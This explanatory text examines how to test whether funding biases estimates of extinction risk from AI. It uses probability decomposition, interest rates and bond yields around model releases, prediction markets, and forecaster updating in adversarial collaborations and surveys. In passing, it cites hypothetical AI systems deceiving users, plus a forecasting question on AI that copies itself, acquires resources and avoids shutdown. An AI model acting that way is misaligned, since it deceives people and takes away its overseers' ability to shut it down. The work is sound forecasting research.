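How an author divides up the problem can push the estimate in one direction. Many people hesitate to give a probability close to 0 or 100%. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can't get more than 26% from a chain of six, even if every premise is nearly certain. Listing separate ways a catastrophe could occur has the opposite effect. Someone who never gives a cause less than 2% will reach at least 12% by adding up six mutually exclusive causes, even if all of them are far-fetched. Psychologists call this second kind of division unpacking, and have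 found that people often give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately.

Small biases in the same direction also accumulate. If an author raises the probability of each of six steps from 70% to 77%, no single change looks suspicious, but the product rises from about 12% to 21%. The estimates remain consistent with each other, so a consistency check won't detect the change.

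### Which way the contradictions lean

A contradiction shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but not which one. If an AI company's employee gives an overall risk below the average of the risks she gives for each scenario, her overall estimate may be too low or her scenario estimates too high. Contradictions are evidence of funding bias only if they tend to go in the same direction in one group and not in others.

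To check whether inconsistencies in risk estimates vary by employer, an investigator could ask each person for an overall estimate, the probability of each scenario and the risk in each one. The investigator would then average the scenario risks, weighted by their probabilities, and subtract the result from the overall estimate. If the average difference were −3 percentage points among company staff and +3 among nonprofit staff, employers might have influenced the overall figure, which journalists quote, more than the details, which few people read. If both groups averaged −3 points, the questionnaire would be a more likely cause than the employers.

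Selection is a weaker explanation for inconsistent answers than for a simple gap between different employers' risk estimates. People who join a safety nonprofit because they think the risk is high should give high answers to the detailed questions too, so their worry alone wouldn't create a contradiction. However, some may have joined because they strongly felt the risk was high, even though their estimates for individual scenarios don't add up to a high total. The investigator could check for this by asking new employees the same questions in their first week.

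LEAP would be a good place to try the test because its panelists already forecast risk by scenario. *Introducing LEAP* reports that its early surveys included 119 people working in AI policy and 76 in industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If all 20 gave overall estimates that were inconsistent with their scenario forecasts, and errors in either direction were equally likely, the probability that 15 or more of the estimates would be too low is about 2%. But the survey format might push everyone's overall estimate down, so the investigator would also need to check how many of the 119 policy respondents gave overall estimates that were too low for their own scenarios.

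## Using interest rates and prediction markets as outside benchmarks

A researcher's estimates can be consistent with each other and still all be too high or too low. To detect that, an investigator needs an estimate from people with different incentives, such as investors. A bond trader who misjudges the future loses money, regardless of what AI companies or foundations want to hear. If she thinks other investors are ignoring a coming upheaval, she can bet against them, and her trades move the price toward her view.

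To use a price as a benchmark for AI forecasts, the investigator has to assume that the price reflects what investors believe about AI. She also has to separate the effect of those beliefs from everything else that moves the price.

### How expectations about AI affect interest rates

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates show when investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. People save to spend later. They have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them far richer in 20 years, and none if they expect it to kill them. In both cases fewer people are willing to lend, so borrowers have to offer more interest. Long-term real rates were low when the economists wrote, so they concluded that investors expected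 neither outcome soon.

The argument rests on a standard formula, which the academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), sets out in more detail. Approximately:

real interest rate = impatience + (risk aversion × expected growth) + annual extinction probability − uncertainty term

Impatience is the return people demand just for waiting. Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If risk aversion is 1, someone whose spending doubles values an extra dollar half as much. The uncertainty term, which is half the variance of growth times the square of risk aversion, lowers the rate because people save more when they are unsure about the future.

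Suppose impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1, expected growth is 2%, and there is no uncertainty or risk of extinction. The real rate is then 1% + 2% = 3%. If investors were sure that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the economists' benchmark for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%. Real rates in the economists' data never went above 5%. Uncertainty about growth with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points would lower the rate by only half a point, or by two points if risk aversion were 2.

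Nobody is sure when transformative AI will arrive, so Chow and colleagues also ran the calculation with probabilities based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts. They put the chance of arrival at 2% a year until 2030, rising in steps to 4%. If transformative AI arrived, humanity would go extinct with a probability of 15%, and otherwise growth would jump to 30%. The model then gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Because the model overestimates the rate even without AI, the economists rely on how much AI adds to it:

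| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (the Cotra forecasts) | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The economists concluded that investors were decisively rejecting timelines of less than ten years and did not give transformative AI particularly high odds even within 30 to 50 years. If investors were wrong and real rates should have been three percentage points higher, people who bet on a rise could have made roughly $1 trillion in the market for US government bonds alone. The economists think it is more reasonable to start by assuming that investors are right.

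Real rates have risen since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on March 31, Halperin gives the 30-year real rate as 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still sees no sign that investors expect 30% growth soon, though he says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect 5% growth instead of 2% or 3%. The rate has risen 1.15 points since the end of 2022, about what the model predicts if investors went from ruling out transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance by 2043. But a change of one point could easily have nothing to do with AI, since the real rate rose by about two points during 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

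The evidence for the formula is better for growth than for extinction. Chow and colleagues use surveys covering 89 countries to show that real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. For extinction, they found almost no research on interest rates and relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People seem to invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but these studies can't show how bond prices would respond to a danger that threatens everyone.

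Interest rates may also fail to track expected growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if AI creates new goods that people badly want, money could remain as valuable to rich people as to poor ones, and the prospect of abundance would not raise interest rates. The prospect of extinction would still raise them.

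### How bond yields moved around AI releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it is more precise to look at how rates change when investors receive news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The July 2026 version of the paper covers releases from November 2022 to December 2025. They measured the yields of US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises.

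The formula predicts that yields would have risen if the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. Instead, yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and the fall lasted for about six weeks after the release. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years by about 1%. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

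Bond yields move every day, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the result. In a permutation test, they picked random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as there were real releases, and measured the change in yields around them. They repeated this 5,000 times and counted how often the change was at least as extreme as the one around the real releases. For ten-year bonds, the p-value was below 0.005 using 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 0.04 using 30.

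After correction for testing many maturities and two kinds of bond, the p-value was 0.039 for the shorter window and 0.132 for the longer one. The permutation test assumes that companies' release dates are as good as random within each year. A different test, which keeps the release dates and shifts the bond data in time, doesn't need that assumption and gave corrected p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for the same windows. The evidence for a fall is therefore fairly good over a few weeks and weak over a longer period.

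The two economists then used Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, to separate the releases by whether they seemed to be good or bad news about the speed of AI progress. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 in the permutation test. Any change around the other 13 was well within the range of chance.

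A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, so the economists checked whether yields fell more when the forecast moved further toward an early date. Yields did so over the shorter window (p = 0.003), but not clearly over the longer one (p = 0.441). A constant bias among Metaculus users would not affect these results, because the economists used only changes in the forecast.

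Thirty releases are a small sample, and 16 of them came in 2025, often so close together that their effects overlap. Two models came out on March 14, 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shook the bond market. Dropping any one release date made little difference to the results, but dropping certain combinations of two or three made the fall in yields statistically insignificant.

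### Why the price can't separate extinction from abundance

To work out what investors might have been thinking, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model in which everyone shares the same prospects. They estimated that the average release lowered long-term rates by 0.098 points, after comparison with other dates, and that changes in uncertainty explained very little of this. That leaves two unknowns:

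(risk aversion × change in expected growth) + change in annual probability of an extreme outcome = −0.098 points

The economists set risk aversion at 2. If growth expectations explain everything, investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points per release. If extreme outcomes explain everything, investors lowered the annual probability of such an outcome by 0.098 points. These are two readings of one price change, so they can't be added together, and many other combinations fit equally well:

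| Change in expected annual growth | Change in annual probability of an extreme outcome | Effect on the rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.049 points | 0 | −0.098 points |
| 0 | −0.098 points | −0.098 points |
| −0.020 points | −0.058 points | −0.098 points |
| +0.100 points | −0.298 points | −0.098 points |

In the last row, investors have become *more* optimistic about ordinary growth.

An "extreme outcome" can be either human extinction or an economy so abundant that everyone can have whatever they want. Both affect the value of safe bonds in the same way. Suppose a bond pays $100 in 2050. If humanity is extinct by then, nobody can use the $100, and if everyone already has everything they want, the $100 adds nothing to anyone's life. An investor who sees a 1% annual chance of extinction will therefore pay the same price for the bond as one who sees a 1% annual chance of abundance. If investors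 did come to think extreme outcomes less likely, they may have become less afraid of AI or less hopeful about it. They may even have raised their probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points while lowering their probability of abundance by 0.198 percentage points.

The size of the effect is a reason to doubt this reading. Over 30 releases, investors' annual probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by a total of 2.93 points, so it must have started at 2.93% or higher, unless other news raised it between releases. At 2.93% a year, the chance of extinction or boundless abundance within 30 years is about 59%, which few people would have guessed from the low interest rates of 2022. The growth reading is also hard to believe, because investors would have had to cut their forecast of annual growth by 1.47 points.

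Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay out on the same date. Extinction or unlimited abundance would make both worthless, so a change in the probability of either should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did change for longer maturities, so extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Investors may also have lowered their expectations of inflation.

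### Other explanations for the fall in yields

Yields could have fallen even if investors expected AI to succeed. AI may shift wealth to people who save a large share of it. If a new model makes rich shareholders richer, they will want to put some of their gains into safe bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers yields. Or the people who rely on safe bonds may expect to lose income to AI, so they save more even though the economy is growing faster.

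Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has modelled this second possibility. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate in his model falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. His earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), gave the opposite result. In that model, households that are wealthier when transformative AI arrives control more of the AI labour, so households compete for wealth beforehand and one-year interest rates rise from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Since the result depends on how the model assumes AI will affect households, low rates alone don't prove that investors expect little from AI.

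Yields could also fall because AI makes government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would make US debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 70 basis points. At that rate, about 0.014 points of extra growth would be enough to lower yields by ten basis points. The yield estimate is uncertain, since the article later gives 101 basis points for the same scenario. If this explanation were right, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found that its price mostly didn't move.

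Results from a different sample of models cast doubt on the fall itself. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to an earlier version of the two economists' list. He studied 24 closed and 23 open releases. Fifteen trading days after release, 30-year yields had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points relative to trend for closed models but risen by 11 to 15 for open ones. When he combined the two kinds, the effect was roughly zero.

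Forecasts of general AI moved about equally around open and closed releases, so beliefs about how soon it will arrive don't easily explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Investors may instead expect closed models to enrich a few companies and open models to spread the gains, which would fit the explanation about wealth. They could also believe, as some critics of open release do, that open models make extinction more likely. Björkegren can't tell which explanation is right, and he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later. Andrews and Farboodi did find a difference, which persisted with weaker statistical support when they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek.

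### Why nobody can collect on a bet against humanity

Prediction markets have a different problem. Traders can buy and sell a contract on exactly the event in question, but if that event is human extinction, nobody will be alive to collect the payout. Suppose a contract pays $100 if AI causes human extinction by 2100. A price of $5 would normally suggest that traders put the risk at about 5%. But a researcher who puts the risk at 25% has no more reason to pay $25 for this contract than one who puts it at 0.1%. The price should therefore be close to zero whatever traders believe, and a reader who treated it as a probability would always conclude that the risk is low.

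The long wait creates an error in the other direction. Suppose an enthusiast with no interest in profit pushes the price to $10. A trader who is certain that humanity will survive can buy the opposite side for $90 and receive $100 in 2100. That is a return of about 0.14% a year over 74 years. In inflation-protected bonds at 2.75%, the same $90 would grow to about $670 after inflation. No sensible trader would tie up money for decades to correct the error, so the price could stay far above zero for reasons unrelated to the risk.

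Metaculus users don't stake money on their forecasts, so none of their money is locked up, but they also can't earn a market return by correcting a mistaken forecast. Chow and colleagues therefore distinguish both Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, from financial markets. Andrews and Farboodi likewise expect Metaculus forecasts to react to news more slowly than bond prices do.

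One remedy is to give the worried person money up front, as a loan. Chow and colleagues describe someone who believes there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If she borrows $10 now, she expects to repay it only half the time, so she should accept any interest rate up to 100%. Unlike a bet that interest rates will rise, borrowing benefits her even if extinction comes overnight, before other investors notice the danger.

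Such loans could reveal large differences in belief but not small ones. Suppose a sceptic lends a worried researcher $100 for ten years when the ordinary real interest rate is 3%. A normal borrower would repay $134. If the researcher puts the chance of extinction within the decade at 20%, she should be willing to promise up to $168. If she puts it at 1%, she should promise only about $136, and the lender would probably want more than the extra $2 to cover the chance that she goes bankrupt. She would also need something worthwhile to spend the money on now for the loan to appeal to her.

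An exchange could compensate traders for the long wait by investing their stakes and paying them the interest, but they still couldn't collect their winnings after an extinction. It could instead settle the contract in 2030 according to what a panel of experts then thinks the risk is. Traders could then collect, but they would be betting on the panel's opinion. If the panel tended to overestimate the risk, a good trader would bet on a high estimate, and the price would no longer be an independent check on the researchers.

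Chow and colleagues also propose markets in long-term economic growth, such as bonds whose payments rise with national income. These could help separate the effect of expected growth on interest rates from the effect of expected extinction. Both a growth-linked bond and an ordinary one would be worthless after extinction, so the ratio of their prices would depend only on what investors expect if humanity survives. An investigator could use that ratio to estimate expected growth and subtract its effect from the real interest rate. The remainder would still include people's impatience, which nobody knows to within a fraction of a percentage point. The method also requires enough trading in growth-linked bonds for their price to be reliable.

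### Whether investors are neutral

Prices can be biased even in a heavily traded market. Wealthier people have more influence on prices, as Chow and colleagues note, and some of the richest investors own large stakes in AI companies. Pension funds and central banks buy government bonds for reasons that have little to do with AI. Investors may also make similar errors, since none of them has experience with an extinction or a decade of 30% growth.

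Market prices do sometimes reflect information before it becomes public. Chow and colleagues note that the share price of lithium producers rose by 461% after the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. But some people already knew what the bombs contained, and traders could profit from a correct guess within months. Chow and colleagues say that the ability of markets to forecast over long periods still needs testing.

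Investors also disagree with one another. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin observes that people in San Francisco are committing tens of billions of dollars on the belief that AI will soon transform the economy, while bond prices do not reflect that belief. An investigator could therefore choose bonds to get a reassuring benchmark or the value of AI companies to get a dramatic one.

Turning a price into a forecast also requires an economic model, and the economists who build these models receive outside funding too. Chow and colleagues thank a fund at MIT and the Institute for Humane Studies for financial support, and Björkegren discloses a fellowship with Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. Nothing suggests that this support influenced the results, but anyone using a market benchmark still needs to ask who chose the assumptions.

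### What a gap between researchers and investors would show

Interest rates are most useful for checking very short timelines. Suppose nonprofit researchers give transformative AI a 50% chance within ten years. In the model of Chow and colleagues, the 30-year real rate should be about 6.5 points higher if investors share that forecast. Since the actual rate is 2.75%, the rate without AI would have to be almost −4% for investors to share the forecast and the model to be right. The researchers may therefore be expecting AI too soon, and if company staff gave dates closer to the market's, bias among the nonprofit researchers would be somewhat more plausible. But investors may be underestimating AI progress, as many forecasters have, or the model may be wrong in the way Maresca's later work suggests.

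A difference between estimates of risk would barely show in interest rates. In the same model, raising the chance that transformative AI is misaligned, and so causes extinction, from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year real rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be spending about 14 times as much as before, so with risk aversion of 1 an extra dollar would be worth only 7% of what it is worth today, compared with nothing after extinction. That difference has little effect on the price of a bond.

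Interest rates also can't reliably distinguish between the more moderate estimates that researchers usually give. Spread evenly over 75 years, a 5% risk of extinction adds about 0.07 percentage points to the real interest rate, and a 25% risk adds about 0.38 points. The difference is about 0.3 points, but the model missed the actual rate by 1.2 points in 2022, even with AI left out. With risk aversion of 1, expecting annual economic growth to be 0.3 points higher would also raise the rate by 0.3 points.

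## Testing whether researchers update unevenly on alarming and reassuring evidence

An investigator can examine how people change their estimates of extinction risk when new evidence arrives, even though interest rates can't be used to determine whether 5% or 25% is the better estimate. Suppose a researcher raises her estimate sharply whenever a study finds that AI systems deceive their users, but barely lowers it when an equally good study finds that they don't. Her estimate will drift upward whatever the true risk is. If this habit were common among nonprofit staff, and the opposite habit were common among company staff, funding bias would be a plausible cause.

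The test assumes that the alarming and reassuring evidence are equally strong, or that the investigator knows how strong each is. The investigator also needs the right scale for comparing how much researchers update.

### What an even-handed update looks like

Someone who puts the risk at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Evidence with a ratio of 1/3 lowers them to 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. The two pieces of evidence are equally strong, and one would exactly cancel the other, but the estimate rises by 15 percentage points in one case and falls by 6.4 in the other. The imbalance depends on where the person starts:

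| Starting estimate | After alarming evidence (ratio 3) | After reassuring evidence (ratio 1/3) | Changes in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12% | 0.36% | 0.04% | +0.24 and −0.08 |
| 10% | 25% | 3.6% | +15 and −6.4 |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | +25 and −25 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 75% | +6.4 and −15 |

All four people respond evenly, but an investigator who compared percentage points would wrongly conclude that those with low estimates lean toward alarm and the person at 90% leans toward reassurance. She can avoid this mistake by using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because every change in the table has the same size on that scale, about 1.1.

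### Tests that use only a person's forecasts

The investigator rarely knows the likelihood ratio of real evidence. Two tests avoid this problem because they need only a series of forecasts from the same person.

One test looks for revisions that are predictable in direction. If a researcher expects to be more worried next month, she already has a reason to be more worried today. Suppose a safety evaluation gives an alarming result 75% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 25% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratios are then 3 for an alarming result and 1/3 for a reassuring one. A researcher at 10% should expect an alarming result with a probability of 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 30%. Her average estimate after the evaluation is:

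0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 3.6% = 10%

The alarming result would move her estimate further, but it is less likely, so the average revision is zero. If she instead updates fully on alarming results but only half as far, in log-odds, on reassuring ones, a reassuring result lowers her estimate only to 6%, and her average estimate after the evaluation is 11.7%. Over many evaluations, the investigator would see an upward drift in her estimates.

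The other test compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published it in 2021. They measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p* × (1 − *p*). For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The researcher at 10% starts with an uncertainty of 0.09, and the evaluation lowers it by 0.0096 on average, which is also her average squared change.

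Someone who goes from 10% to 30% and back accumulates 0.08 of movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, and ends as uncertain as he began. A second round trip brings his total to 0.16, while a rational forecaster starting at 10% would accumulate at most 0.09 on average, however long she kept forecasting. He is probably overreacting to news, but an eventful period could produce the same record by chance, so the investigator needs many series of forecasts. Because squaring removes the direction of each change, excess movement is evidence of overreaction but not of a lean toward alarm.

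### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The XPT's superforecasters and experts hardly changed each other's forecasts on AI, although Karger and colleagues note that they had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments for extinction before, and another commentator noticed that discussion had declined during the tournament.

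The Forecasting Research Institute ran a later project in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about AI. It helps to test these explanations because it was smaller and more intensive. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which participants try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" safety researchers and generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

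The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group in which they summarised each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. They therefore saw more of the other side's case than the concerned group did, so a larger update by the sceptics would not have shown that they were more open-minded.

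The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Estimates changed as follows:

| Group | Median | Mean | Individual changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% to 0.12% | 0.54% to 0.46% | 5 up, 4 down, 1 corrected a typo |
| Concerned | 25% to 20% | 28.4% to 23.8% | 0 up, 6 down |

The concerned group's median moved 250 times as far as the sceptics' in percentage points but only about 1.6 times as far in log-odds, so the concerned group was not much more flexible. The sceptics' shift had no clear direction, since their median rose while their mean fell.

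All six concerned participants who changed their estimates lowered them. If each had independently been equally likely to go up or down, this would have happened only one time in 64. But the participants were reading the same news, so their six revisions may be little more informative than one. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had become less worried because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously. One had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a less final AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

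The project grouped people by their beliefs, not by who paid them, so it did not directly test for funding bias. But its method would suit such a test, because participants stated in advance how they would respond to particular events.

### Evidence that each side said would move it

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers might change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and developed four questions meant to take an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

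They then ranked the questions by "value of information", a measure of how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate. It takes account of how likely each answer is, so a shocking event that hardly anyone expects scores low. These are the median answers on five events that might happen by 2030:

| Event | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
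| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction through AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution for aligning AI with human goals | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
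| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

The sceptics' largest changes in the table are upward, multiplying their odds by about ten. The concerned group's largest changes are downward, and agreement on a solution would divide its odds by about 16. This pattern follows from the rule that expected revisions must average zero, so it doesn't by itself show that either group is open-minded. If a sceptic at 0.1% thinks a frightening discovery is very unlikely, her estimate can rise a lot if it happens and barely fall if it doesn't. To be consistent, she can give at most a 10% chance to her estimate ending up at 1% or higher.

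Each group's most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The sceptics would completely ignore a change of mind among safety researchers. They may distrust those researchers, or they may think that researchers who start with very high estimates could halve them without learning anything a sceptic didn't already know. Several popular topics had no effect on the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require AI testing.

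Whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities by the end of 2030 was the best question for bringing the groups together, but even its answer would do little to reduce their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators find the abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If not, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that evaluators find the abilities, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues, using a logarithmic measure, put the reduction at about 5%.

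With statements like Yael's, an investigator can compare a person's later revision with the one they said they would make, without knowing how strong the evidence really is. If evaluators find the abilities and Yael moves her estimate only to 25%, she has reacted less than she said she would. Suppose company staff revised their estimates as promised after reassuring answers but not after alarming ones, and nonprofit staff did the reverse. That would be better evidence of funding bias than a gap between their original estimates, because selection on beliefs alone would not obviously make the two groups depart from their promised revisions in opposite directions.

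Other news will also have affected everyone by 2030, so the investigator should ask participants to explain each revision. An event may also turn out milder than a participant had pictured. A sceptic who imagined an AI escaping from a government's control could reasonably revise their view very little if the event only technically met the evaluators' criteria. Most of the questions can be answered "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. An earlier check would mainly capture reactions to events that had happened, many of them alarming. It would miss the reassurance people should feel when an event they had been waiting for never happens.

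Reassurance from finding nothing can look like bias. If evaluators find nothing, Yael's estimate should fall from 22.9% to 19.4% over about seven and a half years, or about half a percentage point a year. She could not have predicted this steady decline in 2023, because she gave a 31.5% chance to the discovery that would have raised her estimate. The estimates of everyone waiting for the same warning sign would fall together, so a steady decline across a whole group doesn't prove bias either. To show bias, an investigator would have to find estimates moving steadily in the same direction on many questions with unrelated answers.

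### Why disagreement can last without bias

Misunderstanding does not easily explain why the groups still disagreed, since each could summarise the other's best arguments. Both also thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of the probability of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% among the concerned and 30% among sceptics.

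Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to differences in general outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that many animals died out after a more intelligent species arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute also suggests the groups may have differed in personality, because sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often. The study doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, but it can't show how much of the gap, if any, came from funding.

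Two people who start from different views about how often new technologies cause disasters can both follow Bayes' rule and still disagree after reading the same evidence. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to make such disagreement irrational, but it assumes that people start with identical prior beliefs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people with identical priors must end up with the same estimate if they have common knowledge of each other's current estimates and rationality. The paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic.

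Scientists in other fields also often leave adversarial collaborations without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the study classified as "complicated". The stalemate over AI is therefore weak evidence that anything unusual, such as funding, kept people from changing their minds.

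### Groups that changed their estimates

People's forecasts sometimes converge without a debate. In the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, LEAP asked its panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them fell by about half.

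The superforecasters may have changed their forecasts more because events had surprised them more, or because they had seen the experts' earlier answers. Neither explanation involves a bias. Most people changed little, and 74% stayed within one level of their original forecast. Another 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than a level, and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more than a level. If large changes were equally likely in both directions, an imbalance at least this big would occur more than a fifth of the time.

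A higher number on this scale also isn't necessarily more alarming, since electricity and agriculture weren't catastrophes. In the later survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. To test for uneven updating, LEAP would need to ask about harm and repeat the question many times.

The Harvard survey measured changes in estimates of catastrophe over only a single evening. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation with him, before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, so Soares was helping to measure how persuasive he had been.

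Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 went up, six went down and 54 stayed in the same answer range. Those who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
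| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Even-handed updating would produce this pattern, because an argument is new evidence only to people who haven't already taken it into account. But newcomers may also be easier to persuade with a bad argument. Attendees who expected the talk to persuade them should have raised their estimates before they arrived. But they all heard the same talk, so their estimates may all have risen because it was more convincing than they expected.

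*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that the self-selected attendees may also have felt pressure to report more worry afterwards. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Most importantly, the main speaker argued for one side. To test whether an audience reacts more to alarm than to reassurance, the organisers would have to randomly assign people to equally persuasive talks arguing opposite sides.

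### When uneven updating is reasonable

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and both sides were more confident after reading the mixed evidence. Psychologists call this kind of uneven updating biased assimilation.

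Other experiments found that people respond more to good news than to bad. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked volunteers how likely they were to suffer various misfortunes, told them the average rates, and asked again. The volunteers changed their answers more when the average rate was lower than their first estimate. In 2016 Punit Shah and colleagues argued that this method could make perfectly rational people look optimistic, a problem similar to the one with percentage points.

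Whether evidence about AI risk is good news for a researcher may depend on who pays them. If material interests affect how researchers update, company staff should react more to reassuring evidence and nonprofit staff to alarming evidence.

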